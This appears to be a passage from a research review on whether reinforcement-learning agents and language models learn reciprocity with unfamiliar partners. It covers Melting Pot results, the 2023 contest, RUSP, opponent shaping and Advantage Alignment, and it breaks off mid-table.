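Across the whole suite, the shared-reward agents scored lower than the selfish ones. Leibo and colleagues attribute much of this gap to the agents having learned in training only how to cooperate with cooperators, which let defectors exploit them in the tests. Sharing a reward also makes learning harder, because an agent can't easily tell which of its actions raised the average reward and may learn to do nothing while others earn the reward.

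An eight-player version of the prisoner's dilemma shows how wide the gap could be. Players collect tokens for cooperating or defecting, then fire a beam at another player to start an encounter. The tokens each player carries determine how it plays. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a defector who meets a cooperator gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Whoever earns less sits out for 200 of the episode's 1,000 steps. The scores below are for A3C.

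| Situation | Selfish | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|
| Eight familiar agents | 7.1 | 20.0 |
| One agent visits seven unconditional cooperators | 30.9 | 5.7 |
| Two defectors visit six agents | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| One agent visits seven bots that forgive one defection | 52.3 | 8.7 |
| One agent visits seven bots that forgive none | 32.9 | 9.1 |

Exploitation by defectors explains the third row, where the shared-reward agents earned over two-thirds less than they did among themselves, but not the second, where the bots cooperate. The second result may come from the rule for ties. When two cooperators meet, both earn the same, but the one who fired the beam stays in the game while the other sits out. An agent that shares its reward loses nothing if a partner fires first, so it may never have learned to fire quickly.

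Exploitation also doesn't explain the results in the suite's version of Bach or Stravinsky, where a mismatch earns both players nothing. Selfish and shared-reward OPRE agents did about equally well with their training partners, earning 10.4 and 10.6. Among bots that always chose Bach, the selfish agents earned 8.9 and the shared-reward agents 1.6. This is closer to the clash of conventions in Hanabi. Training with a shared reward seems to have left agents less able to adjust to unfamiliar partners in general, including partners that don't exploit them.

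The last two rows of the table matter most for reciprocity. Their bots start by cooperating, but once other players have defected on them often enough, they try to defect in every later encounter. When the bots forgave one defection, the selfish agent earned six times as much as the cooperative one, and its low score among its own kind suggests that it mostly defected. Leibo and colleagues had expected a visitor to do best by cooperating until near the end and then defecting. The bots retaliate against everybody, not just the offender, so with seven bots and one visitor, most of the retaliation falls on other bots. A high score among reciprocating bots is therefore not evidence that an agent reciprocates.

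Clean Up gave the opposite ranking. Selfish agents of all three kinds earned essentially nothing with one another, because none learned to clean. Only shared-reward agents did much better than random. The best of them, trained with V-MPO, earned 188.6 apples each among themselves, 28.4 when three free-riders replaced three familiar agents, and 250.5 when the only stranger was a reciprocating bot. The last figure doesn't show that the agents responded to the bot's cooperation, because they would also have earned more by behaving exactly as before while the bot did some of their cleaning.

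Although shared-reward training mostly failed by the main score, it usually benefited the unfamiliar bots. Leibo and colleagues measured the bots' earnings in the scenarios where focal agents were not the majority, and found that the bots earned more on average alongside shared-reward agents than alongside selfish ones. The exceptions were the cooking games and the games about chemical reactions, where the shared-reward agents had not learned the task well enough to be useful.

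All these results come from a single training run for each algorithm and substrate. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison with three runs each, on a suite that had grown to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. Shared-reward agents again did worse overall and were the only ones to learn Clean Up, but this time they also did best in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the open orchard. The paper changed both the algorithms and the scenarios, so it isn't clear which change was responsible. Either way, how well shared reward does in any one game depends on details that have little to do with cooperation in general.

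Agapiou and colleagues also warn about the normalised scores that most summaries use. Even a score near 1 can mean very little, because the scale only runs from the worst agent tested (0) to the best (1). The worst is usually a random agent, and the best is usually an "exploiter", a selfish agent trained directly on the scenario. In Coins, random play loses so many points that every trained agent appears to do well, although none had learned to cooperate. In the Clean Up scenario with free-riders, the exploiter did no better than random play, because a selfish learner never discovers cleaning.

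### The 2023 contest

A contest in 2023 tested what people could achieve when they set out to do well on Melting Pot. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, describe four substrates, all of which mix common and conflicting interests:

- the prisoner's dilemma with tokens
- Clean Up
- Allelopathic Harvest, in which 16 players with different tastes do best if they all plant the same colour of berry
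- Territory: Rooms, in which nine players claim walls for income and can break into one another's rooms.

Participants could practise on 22 public scenarios. For ten days they also received scores on 12 hidden ones and could revise their agents in response. The final ranking used all 51 hidden scenarios, including those 12, with 80 episodes of each. Of the 23 teams that reached this stage, eight beat the best earlier baseline.

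The winning entry was a set of hand-written programs, one for each substrate, with no learned behavior. *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes its rules, which contain almost no reciprocity. In the prisoner's dilemma, the program preferred defection tokens and picked up cooperation tokens only when it could see no defection tokens. In Clean Up, its designated cleaners left to eat if they saw enough other players in the river, whereas a reciprocator would clean because others were cleaning. Stopping can be efficient, since extra cleaners add little, but it leaves the work to any stranger willing to do it.

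The winner did have a way to recognise copies of itself. In Territory: Rooms, each copy began with a fixed routine of turning and firing its claiming beam. The program treated any neighbour that didn't perform the routine as a stranger and tried to get within range and zap it. Players zapped out of this game don't come back. A stranger that had harmed nobody failed this test just as an aggressor did, so the agents were responding to group membership rather than to how the stranger had treated them.

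In one episode from the contest videos, two focal agents worked together to eliminate the only bot and then shared the territory. This was a success under the contest's scoring because both agents earned more and the bot's loss didn't count.

In Clean Up, some focal agents lined up at set places on the map at the start to identify one another. The unfamiliar bots in that scenario reciprocated by cleaning once a focal agent had begun. The focal agents exploited this by starting the bots cleaning and then eating apples for the rest of the episode. Bots that clean whenever another player is cleaning can keep one another working after the player who started them has left.

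Other successful teams had similar aims. Two of them wrote that the ideal in the prisoner's dilemma was to cooperate with focal agents and defect against everyone else. One of the two couldn't reliably tell these groups apart by sight, so it trained its agents to cooperate with everyone, which it expected to score better than defecting against everyone. A third team, which also wrote its rules by hand, came closest to reciprocity. Its agents tried to cooperate, but switched to defection once the defections they met reached a limit of five.

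Trivedi and colleagues found that, among the top 12 entries, those with high focal scores often left the bots with poor returns. The problem was worst for hand-written programs. The organisers had assumed that entrants would use reinforcement learning, and that learned agents wouldn't exploit the difference between focal agents and bots. An agent that never meets a bot in training can't learn to exploit that difference, but a programmer who has read the scoring rule can write a program that does.

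The contest's overall average also hid large differences between substrates. The two highest-ranked teams did very well in some substrates and badly in others, and the winner was especially weak in the prisoner's dilemma. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that future contests should rank entries within each substrate and use several measures of welfare.

### Inferring reciprocity from scores

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, tried to infer from the contest results what each entry was good at. They used the organisers' labels for the 51 hidden scenarios, such as "reciprocity" or "forgiveness", which mark the social skills each scenario supposedly requires. If an entry's scores fall sharply wherever a label appears, the entry probably lacks that skill.

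The model has one number θⱼ, between 0 and 1, for an entry's ability to meet each demand j. Another number, ρ, is its base chance, which applies to every demand that a scenario doesn't make. With seven demands, the expected score is a product of seven factors:

expected score = λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λ₇, where λⱼ = θⱼ if the scenario has label j, and λⱼ = ρ if it doesn't

Multiplying means that strength in one skill can't fully make up for weakness in another. Tešić and colleagues rescaled each score to between 0 and 1 and used Bayesian inference to find the values of θ and ρ that best explained each entry's results. They fitted the model to 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. For most entries, the model predicted the held-out scores better than the entry's average did.

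The next table compares one entry from the winning team with one from the fourth-placed team. The last two columns follow from the formula.

| Entry | Base chance ρ | Reciprocity θ | Expected score with no labels | Expected score with the reciprocity label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Team 4 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.23 |

The Team 1 entry did better than the Team 4 entry where the scenario made none of the seven demands, but its expected score halved where the scenario called for reciprocity. The Team 4 entry did about equally well in both. Further down the ranking, entries from the teams numbered six to eight also had higher reciprocity estimates (0.61 to 0.67) than Team 1's three entries (0.41 to 0.42). An entry could come first overall despite a low reciprocity estimate because many scenarios didn't call for reciprocity, and the high scorers had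 the highest base chances.

Tešić and colleagues conclude that the leading entries probably gained much of their advantage where cooperation brought no benefit. They found high base chances among both learned and hand-written agents, so the contest's weakness was not only that it allowed hand-written rules.

The labels limit what the method can establish. They mark only whether a demand is present, and some demands are present in very few scenarios. Three of the original 16 labels (partner choice, time pressure and ostracism) always occur together. Teaching and sanctioning do too, so an entry with a high estimate for "teaching" might instead be good at sanctioning. After dropping duplicates, Tešić and colleagues kept only the labels that were associated with lower scores, which left seven.

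Sparse labels make some estimates more uncertain than others. For forgiveness, the model's 94% intervals are 0.65 to 0.97 for the Team 1 entry and 0.55 to 0.83 for the Team 4 entry, so the two can't be ranked. For reciprocity, the intervals are 0.38 to 0.45 for Team 1 and 0.76 to 0.91 for Team 4, a difference too large to be noise.

It is less certain that the difference is about reciprocity. The model doesn't account for which substrate a scenario belongs to. The winner did badly in the prisoner's dilemma, so if many of the scenarios labelled "reciprocity" are set there, its low estimate may partly reflect difficulty with that game. The estimate also depends only on what the focal agents earned. In the 2021 prisoner's dilemma scenarios with bots that reciprocate, selfish agents earned far more than shared-reward agents, so a model of this kind fitted to those scenarios would have given the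 selfish agents the higher ability estimate. A high θ means that an entry did well in scenarios whose designers thought reciprocity was needed, whether or not the entry reciprocated.

### How much a focal score reveals

Leibo and colleagues reasonably counted only focal rewards, because they wanted one measure for the entire suite and the alternative, the total reward of all players, is always zero in purely competitive games. But the contest included no such games. Its organisers defined social welfare as the sum of everyone's rewards but ranked the teams by only the focal agents' share of that sum.

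Whether a high focal score is evidence of cooperation depends on the unfamiliar co-players. When free-riding bots visit in Clean Up, they never clean, so apples grow only if the focal agents clean. A score well above zero is then evidence that the focal agents cooperated, at least with one another. When the unfamiliar co-players are altruists who do all the cleaning, a high score is evidence only that the focal agents ate the apples. A selfish exploiter got the highest score in that scenario in the 2021 tests, 722.6. An average over both kinds of scenario therefore combines scores that are evidence of different things, and the contest's ranking used an average over 51 scenarios.

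Leibo and colleagues and the contest organisers both recommend including the bots' earnings in the evaluation, which would have revealed the agents that eliminated their neighbour. But this wouldn't distinguish reciprocity from unconditional cooperation. An agent that cooperates with everyone can raise the bots' earnings more than a reciprocator does, because it keeps helping bots that give nothing back.

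Testing for reciprocity requires measuring what agents do and comparing it across strangers who behave differently, as Baker did in the simple prisoner's dilemma. Melting Pot could support such a test, since the strangers in its prisoner's dilemma include cooperators, defectors and two kinds of reciprocator, and its substrates record events such as who zapped whom. The published results, however, report earnings. They show that strangers can undo cooperation learned among familiar partners, and that a population can score well while treating strangers badly. No one has measured whether any of the trained populations cooperated more with the strangers who cooperated with them.

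## Does training with varied partners produce reciprocity that carries over?

Many of the agents that did badly in Melting Pot had trained only with partners like themselves. An obvious remedy is to train with a mixture of partners, and a small calculation shows what an agent can learn from one. Suppose it has to choose between tit-for-tat and constant defection in Baker's prisoner's dilemma (T=4, R=2, P=0, S=−2), with a 0.9 chance after each round that another follows. A share q of its partners play tit-for-tat, and the rest always defect. The agent can expect these totals:

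| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects | Average over partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 20 | −2 | 22q − 2 |
| **Always defect** | 4 | 0 | 4q |

Tit-for-tat scores higher when 22q − 2 > 4q, or q > 1/9. A few reciprocators are enough because cooperating with one earns 16 points more than exploiting it once, while tit-for-tat loses only 2 points to a defector.

However, a learner could also defect in the first round, then cooperate from then on if its partner had cooperated. Constant defectors would gain nothing from this strategy. A tit-for-tat partner would retaliate once and then cooperate, giving the learner a total of 4 − 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 20 = 18.4. The strategy therefore averages 18.4q, which beats tit-for-tat when q is below 5/9.

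An agent's first move with an unfamiliar partner therefore depends on how common reciprocators were in its training population. The agent learns to start by cooperating if they were common, but if they were less common, it may learn to reciprocate but start by defecting. Two agents that start by defecting would each mistake the other for a constant defector and never cooperate, even though both would reciprocate cooperation.

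Baker expects a learner that faces half constant defectors and half tit-for-tat players to follow each partner's lead. The calculation supports this: the two strategies that do so earn 9 and 9.2, while constant defection earns 2. But selfish learners that train only with one another usually all end up defecting, so q, the share of partners who reciprocate, stays near zero unless someone adds reciprocators. Morri and colleagues added a frozen reciprocating agent, which in effect set q to 1 for the learner that faced it.

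### Random stakes in one another's rewards

Baker creates varied partners by varying what the agents want. The method is called randomized uncertain social preferences, or RUSP. At the start of each training episode:

1. It sorts the agents into random groups. Some agents may be alone.
2. Within each group, it draws random weights for how much each agent values its own reward and the other members' rewards. Each agent's weights add up to 1.
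3. It gives every agent a noisy reading of these weights and tells the agent how noisy the reading is. The noise level varies from 0 to a chosen maximum, and is drawn separately for each agent and each relationship.

Suppose an agent puts weight v on its partner's reward and 1 − v on its own. If it cooperates, it loses 2 points and its partner gains 4, so its weighted reward changes by 4v − 2(1 − v) = 6v − 2. When v is above 1/3, cooperating is worthwhile even in a single round. The agent should therefore cooperate in some episodes and not in others, but it may not be able to distinguish them from its noisy reading of v.

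An agent with poor information about whether it shares rewards with its partner may have a partner who knows more. Because agents share rewards in groups, a partner's cooperation is a sign that the two have a stake in each other's success. The less informed agent can therefore do well by cooperating when its partner does and defecting when its partner does, even though its reward includes no term for reciprocity.

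Baker tested the agents without the sharing or the noise, so they played the original selfish game and had accurate information about this. Ordinary selfish learners ended up always defecting. RUSP agents learned to cooperate with copies of themselves, and did so faster when training included more noise. They also defected more often against a fixed policy that always defects than against one that always cooperates. This reciprocity was less stable without noise in training.

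Reciprocity also depended on how agents shared rewards. It never emerged when teammates valued each other's rewards equally and knew it. Baker's test for reciprocity in this experiment was lenient, since an agent passed if it defected just one more time against the constant defector than against the constant cooperator.

Further experiments support the idea that agents learn to reciprocate because they have different information. When both agents received the same noisy reading with the same noise level, they ended up always defecting. When their noise levels matched but their readings differed, they cooperated with each other but often kept cooperating with a partner that always defected. During training, RUSP by default replaces each agent with a randomly chosen earlier version 10% of the time, and Baker found that this also made reciprocity much more stable.

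### Partners the agent has only watched

Baker also trained groups of three, in which two agents played each round while the third watched. In one test, a fixed cooperator or a fixed defector took one of the three places. The agent under test watched until the final round, then played this partner for the first time. RUSP agents defected much more often against the defector than against the cooperator, so they had used what they saw it do to others. Selfish learners and agents trained without noise never learned to do this.

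This is direct evidence of reciprocity toward a new partner, since the agent and the fixed policy had not played together before. The agents could see the round number but not when the game would end, so the result doesn't show that they would help when there was no chance of getting help in return.

A harder test required the agent to remember who deserved what:

1. The agent played a few rounds with another RUSP agent, so that the two could build up trust.
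2. That second agent then played against a constant defector while the first agent watched.
3. The first agent played both of them.

The right response is to cooperate with the old partner and defect against the defector. But the old partner may have just defected in response to the defector, so the agent has to distinguish retaliation from unprovoked defection. RUSP agents cooperated more with the old partner, up to 60% more in some runs, but they were far from perfect. Only agents trained with noise and with frequent play against old versions learned to favour the old partner at all. Baker later found that reputation emerged much more reliably when the random weights could also be negative, so that some agents were rewarded when others lost.

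*The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) addresses reputation more directly by training an agent against frozen opponents that follow some of the "leading eight", a set of social norms known to sustain cooperation through reputation. The agent learned to treat partners differently according to their reputations, and still did so when the experiment ruled out direct reciprocity. Because these opponents were its training partners, the result shows that an agent can learn to use reputation when others already do, but doesn't show whether it would keep doing so with unfamiliar partners that follow other norms.

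In Clean Up and Harvest, RUSP agents earned about as much collectively as agents trained by earlier methods, and the noise made no important difference. Baker measured only the group's reward in these games. Random reward sharing alone could have made the agents generous without making them reciprocal, and only a test with free-riders would show whether they were reciprocal.

### Working out the partner during the game

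Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, vary the partners themselves and keep every agent selfish. Their learners play a 100-round prisoner's dilemma with Baker's payoffs halved, so mutual cooperation is worth 1 a round. Each learner plays half its games against another learner and half against a simple random strategy defined by five probabilities: the chance of cooperating in the first round, and the chance of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Each probability is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1.

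The learner isn't told which kind of partner it has and must infer this from the moves so far, using a network with a memory of the whole game. The network's weights stay fixed during a game, but its behaviour can change as its memory records more moves. Researchers call this in-context learning.

Weis and colleagues tried two learning algorithms. One was A2C, a standard algorithm for training naive learners. Their own method, predictive policy improvement, trains a network to predict the next move, observation and reward. Before each move, the agent uses this network to simulate the next 15 rounds many times and estimate the reward Q that would follow from each action. It then adjusts the network's predicted probability p for each action:

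new probability ∝ p × exp(βQ)

Here β controls how strongly the agent favours actions with a higher estimated reward. The games it plays this way become training data for the next version of the network.

Agents trained by either algorithm learned to cooperate with other learners. To find out why, Weis and colleagues broke the process into stages:

1. They trained an agent only against random strategies. It learned to identify a fixed partner during the game and to move towards the best response to it.
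2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, as M-FOS had done against naive learners. It drew the frozen agent into cooperating on unequal terms.
3. They trained two extortioners against each other. Each pushed the other toward cooperation, both within a game and from one round of training to the next.

In the last stage, two extortioners meet, and each has a reason to cooperate because an extortioner's partner gains by cooperating more. These stages overlap in the full experiment. The random strategies keep the agents adaptable, which makes them open to extortion, and their attempts to extort each other then lead to cooperation.

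Two further experiments support this account. When Weis and colleagues removed the random strategies, the learners ended in mutual defection. The same thing happened when the random strategies stayed but each learner received either its partner's five probabilities or a signal that the partner was another learner. An agent with that signal doesn't need to work out how another learner will behave, so it has no reason to adapt to it during the game, and an extortioner has no adaptation to exploit.

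This second result shows that training with varied partners wasn't enough to make the agents cooperate with their own kind. They do so only because training also prevented them from recognising their own kind at the start.

The process is also fragile with A2C. The extortioner trained with A2C earned about 1.25 a round against the frozen agent, more than mutual cooperation yields, while the one trained with predictive policy improvement earned about 0.9. When two A2C extortioners trained together, they first moved toward cooperation, but some pairs later returned to defection, depending on the random seed.

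### How different are the test partners?

Baker's fixed cooperator and defector were new to the agents, but the agents had probably seen similar behaviour in training, where a partner that valued the agent's reward highly could cooperate throughout and a selfish partner could defect throughout. The tests show that agents can tell these two extremes apart, including by watching, but not how they would respond to a partner that alternates, retaliates late or follows another standard of fairness.

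Weis and colleagues tested their agents against fixed strategies from the same family as those used in training, each defined by five probabilities. Some well-known strategies in this family are almost absent from the training games. A random strategy has a one in 10,000 chance of having all four replies within 0.1 of tit-for-tat's, and the chance is the same for unconditional cooperation. An agent that responds well to either has probably generalized from less clear-cut examples. The family excludes strategies that depend on more than the last round, such as amTFT with its running debit, so the fixed strategies don't test transfer to those. The learners' cooperation with one another doesn't test transfer either, because they trained together.

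The random strategies also give an agent little reason to be generous. Over a long game, always cooperating beats always defecting only if it raises the partner's rate of cooperation by more than one half, and only about 7% of random strategies respond that strongly. Partway through training, Weis and colleagues' agents defected heavily once they had identified a partner that didn't resemble tit-for-tat.

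Unlike tit-for-tat, a partner that always cooperates never punishes defection. An agent that seeks the best response should exploit such a partner as soon as it can tell the two apart, which requires the agent to defect at least once.

With Baker's payoffs, this experiment is cheap. Suppose the agent defects in the first round, cooperates in the second, and watches whether the partner retaliated. Afterwards it exploits a partner that didn't retaliate and cooperates with one that did. Compared with steady cooperation, this has the following effects:

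- Against tit-for-tat, the agent's total falls from 20 to 18.4, a loss of 1.6.
- Against an unconditional cooperator, its total rises from 20 to 4 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 40 = 38.2, a gain of 18.2.

If all of an agent's partners are either reciprocators or unconditional cooperators, testing each one with a defection increases the agent's return when more than about 8% are unconditional cooperators. Adding a few unconditional cooperators to a training population can therefore teach an agent to test every stranger this way. Variety can help or harm reciprocity, depending on the partners included. Defectors teach an agent to protect itself, reciprocators teach it to cooperate, and unconditional cooperators teach it to look for partners it can exploit.

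RUSP agents seem to have learned something different. A perfect best responder in the selfish game would defect in every round against both of Baker's fixed policies, so the two counts would be equal. The counts differed for RUSP agents, so they gave up some points they could have taken from the cooperator. One possible reason is that, in training, a partner that kept cooperating was often one with whom they shared rewards. Baker also reports that agents generally did better when told that their information was uncertain, even though it was accurate and they shared no rewards. This fits the idea that their cooperation depends partly on treating the partner as one who might share their rewards.

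### Varied training for Melting Pot

Melting Pot is a stricter test because it provides strangers that somebody else has trained. In *RPM*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) prepared agents for it with a ranked policy memory. During training, the method saves copies of the agents and sorts them into ranks by the reward they earned. At the start of each episode, it has a 50% chance of replacing all the current agents with saved ones. To fill each place, it picks a rank at random and then a policy from that rank. Most saved policies are weak because they come from early in training, so picking the rank first gives the stronger ones a fair chance of appearing.

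Qiu and colleagues trained agents in six games and tested each in one scenario with unfamiliar bots. They report an average improvement of about 402% over MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO. They also list reciprocity as a property of five of the six games. But a high score in these particular scenarios doesn't require it, as their own descriptions of the best play make clear:

| Game | What the strangers do | What earns the most | What a reciprocator would do |
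|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
| Chicken | Give way | Refuse to give way | Give way |
| Clean Up | Clean and never eat | Eat and never clean | Help with the cleaning |
| Stag hunt | Hunt stag | Hunt stag | Hunt stag |

In the two remaining games, players do best by choosing the same colour, so nobody gains by defecting. An agent has no reason to reciprocate beyond self-interest in any of the six scenarios, and in three of them reciprocating lowers its score.

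Ranking the saved policies mattered most in one of the colour-matching games, where the score fell from 0.76 to 0.22 when Qiu and colleagues drew policies at random instead. In the prisoner's dilemma, the score fell only from 10.56 to 9.78. Even 10.56 is far below the 30.9 that a selfish A3C agent earned with seven unconditional cooperators in the original Melting Pot tests, so the RPM agent wasn't a very good exploiter.

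Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation*, add a way to adapt to partners during the game. Their method, MRDG, also trains against a pool of saved policies, and it keeps a memory of what other agents did in past situations. It looks up the situations most like the present one, and a separate network, called a hypernetwork, uses the actions from those situations to set part of the agent's own network.

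MRDG outscored RPM in every test on the same six games, including 12.3 to 9.8 in the prisoner's dilemma, 34 to 27 in Chicken, and 233 to 152 in Clean Up. If the scenarios were the ones RPM used, these gains came from exploiting unfamiliar partners more effectively. Wang and colleagues describe the agent in Chicken as choosing between cooperation and betrayal according to what its partners do, but constant aggression would also produce a higher score among players that always give way.

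Removing the pool of saved policies, which gives MRDG its varied partners, lowered its score from 14.6 to 7.9 in the stag hunt but only from 12.3 to 10.2 in the prisoner's dilemma. Removing the hypernetwork, which lets the agent adapt, lowered both scores to about 7. Varied partners seem to help most when an agent has to match what others are doing. In the prisoner's dilemma, the hypernetwork mattered more than the variety of partners.

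RPM and MRDG therefore provide good evidence that varied training raises scores with strangers, but almost none about reciprocity.

### Inferring what a stranger values

Learning a separate response to every kind of behaviour isn't the only way to prepare for strangers. An agent could instead try to infer what a stranger cares about. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built an agent that does this, the Bayesian Reciprocator. Theory of mind is the ability to explain behaviour by beliefs and desires. The agent chooses the action that maximises

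Uᵢ = Rᵢ + Σ Bᵢⱼ Rⱼ

Rᵢ is the agent's own payoff, and the sum runs over the other players. Bᵢⱼ is the agent's estimate of the probability that player j follows the same rule. The agent gives more weight to a player's payoff when it is more confident that the player also reciprocates.

In a game where a player can pay 1 to give another player 3, the agent gives if 3B is greater than 1, so if B exceeds 1/3. It starts with B at one half and divides the rest among the other types it considers, here a selfish player and an altruist who values everyone equally. It also allows for a small chance of mistakes, 2.5% in most of the simulations. If its partner moves first and gives, B rises to about 66%. If the partner keeps the money, B falls to about 2.5% and the agent stops giving.

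If the Bayesian Reciprocator has refused to give and its partner then keeps the money, the agent does not take this as clear evidence of selfishness, because a fellow reciprocator might do the same. It distinguishes retaliation from unprovoked defection, which RUSP agents did imperfectly, by estimating what its partner believes about the agent. This estimate assumes that both have seen the same events.

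The rule refers to payoffs rather than particular moves, so it works in games the agent has never played. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested it with a generator that produces a new decision for every interaction, varying the number of options, the costs and the benefits. Tit-for-tat can't play these games because no action has a label such as "cooperate". In simulated evolution, where successful types spread, the Bayesian Reciprocator became the most common type once pairs met at least three times. Selfish players won when pairs met less often. The Reciprocator also succeeded when pairs met only once, if others were likely to see their actions. This success was more fragile, because selfish players took over when observers misread at least 7.5% of actions.

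In the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, the Bayesian Reciprocator was the most common type under most conditions in a contest that included tit-for-tat, more forgiving versions of it, and an extortioner. The classic strategies stopped sustaining cooperation when more than 10% of moves were mistakes, while the Bayesian Reciprocator still prevailed at two to three times that rate.

The Bayesian Reciprocator was not trained by reinforcement learning, so it shows what a general form of reciprocity could look like, not what learning produces. Its partners aren't entirely unfamiliar either, because the list of types it considers includes every type in the contest, and it only has to work out which one it has met. It can recognise these few types in many games. Weis and colleagues' agents learned to recognise many partners, but only in one game.

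Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call the agent a "parochial cooperator" because it values only the welfare of players it believes to be like itself. This excludes altruists, who help anybody. As the agent becomes confident that a partner is an altruist, B falls towards zero and the agent stops helping that partner when doing so would lower its own payoff. It is slow to identify altruists in private games, where altruists and reciprocators both begin by cooperating. It identifies them sooner if it can watch them help someone known to be selfish.

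## Do language models trained in social dilemmas reciprocate with opponents they have not met?

Unlike most of the learning agents described so far, which began with random moves, a language model has already been trained on a vast amount of human writing. Some of that writing is about the prisoner's dilemma, so the model may reciprocate before anyone trains it to. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered prompted models in a tournament against 240 classical strategies for the repeated game. The models usually settled into mutual cooperation with highly cooperative strategies and defected more against those that mostly defect. But the prompt named the game, and many texts describe these strategies and how well they do, so the models may have been reproducing good play from their training data.

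This conditional cooperation doesn't extend to one-round games. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models in four social dilemmas, and all six defected throughout when there was only one round.

### Ordinary training makes models greedy

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, examined what happens when models learn from their own rewards in repeated games. They used three two-player games, each ten rounds long:

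- **Prisoner's dilemma.** Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points and mutual defection 1, while a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The researchers left the game's name out of the prompt and labelled the actions A and B, to make it harder for a model to rely on strategies it had read about.
- **Split No-Comm.** The players divide hats, books and balls, ten of each, without talking. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 points apiece to a player. The values change every round, and both players can see them. Each player asks for some number of each item, and if the requests exceed the supply, the players receive shares in proportion to what they asked for.
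- **Trust-and-Split.** The players divide ten coins. Each privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors. Coins are worth 10 points each to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players send each other one message and then make their requests. Both see the hands and requests before the next round.

An example shows why Split No-Comm is a dilemma. Suppose hats are worth 10 to Alice and 1 to Bob, books are worth 1 to Alice and 10 to Bob, and balls are worth 1 to both. If each asks for all of the item they value more and half the balls, each earns 105. If both ask for everything, each earns 60. If only Alice asks for everything, she earns about 112 and Bob about 53, so she gains about 7 points and he loses about 52. Averaged over all possible values, mutual cooperation is worth 127.5 a round and mutual greed 82.5. With these averages, tit-for-tat is stable when the chance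 of another round is at least 0.24, compared with one half in Baker's game, so cooperation should be fairly easy to sustain.

Piche and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning to train models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families by self-play, with each player maximising its own reward. All the models ended up greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model's score started above the payoff for mutual defection and fell to it. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models scored above the level of greedy players for a while, then fell back to that level, while the Llama and Gemma models started with low scores and became greedy straight away. In Trust-and-Split, the trained models told each other the truth about their hands and then each asked for all the coins.

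In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, two naive learners built on Gemma 2 2B, a small model, also ended in mutual defection, even though their prompt labelled the actions C and D.

Models can also become less cooperative without any training in these games. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three stages of seven open models: a base model trained to predict text, a version fine-tuned on example responses, and a final version trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of each played together for 200 rounds. In one game, a player could give up some of its own payoff to benefit two others. When giving was most worthwhile and the players could see the last forty rounds, the base models gave 54% of the time, the fine-tuned versions 16% and the final versions 12%. But the base models gave just as often when giving was least worthwhile, so their choices may have depended little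 on the payoffs.

Liu and colleagues also varied how many past rounds the players could see. Players need some record of their partner's moves to reciprocate, but a longer record reduced cooperation in these models. Across six games, showing forty rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 8 percentage points in the fine-tuned versions and 11 in the final ones, but by only 1 in the base models.

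### Advantage Alignment

LOLA can produce tit-for-tat, but its computing cost grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for language models. Piche and colleagues instead adapted Advantage Alignment, a cheaper form of opponent shaping. Reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if it receives positive credit and less likely if it receives negative credit. Under Advantage Alignment, the credit for the agent's action in round t is

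credit = A₁(t) + βγ A₂(t) Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k), summed over the earlier rounds k

An advantage, A, measures how much better things went for a player after an action than they would have gone on average. The parts of the formula work as follows:

- A₁(t) is the agent's own advantage in the current round. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only this.
- A₂(t) is the partner's advantage in the same round. It is positive if the round went well for the partner.
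- The sum is a record of how well the agent has done so far. The discount factor γ gives recent rounds more weight.
- β sets the strength of the whole second term.

Piche and colleagues used β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 in the prisoner's dilemma. With these values, suppose that defecting now has an advantage of 1 for the agent and −3 for its partner. If the only earlier round went badly for the agent, with an advantage of −2, the credit for defecting is 1 + (0.5 × 0.9) × (−3) × (0.9 × −2) = 3.43, so the agent learns to defect more in this situation. If that round went well, with an advantage of +2, the credit is −1.43 and the agent learns to defect less.

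The record in Advantage Alignment is similar to the Reciprocator's, but it includes everything that has gone well or badly for the agent, whether or not the partner caused it.

The method requires the opponent's rewards during training, but the trained model uses only the information available to any player. It can therefore play an unfamiliar opponent without access to that opponent's rewards or learning rule. Piche and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B this way, eight times for each game. The model played half its training games against its current self and half against earlier versions drawn from a buffer.

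### Results with unfamiliar opponents

The held-out opponents included players that were always greedy and players that always cooperated. In the prisoner's dilemma and Split No-Comm, these were simple scripts. Trust-and-Split requires conversation, so Piche and colleagues used other trained models for that game. The greedy models had learned from their own reward, and the cooperative models from the sum of both players' rewards.

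In the prisoner's dilemma, the Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with copies of themselves and with the unconditional cooperator. Against the constant defector, they lost the first round and then defected. The next table shows average points per round in the other two games, with the first-named player's score first.

| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment and its copy | 109.8, 109.8 | 41.6, 41.6 |
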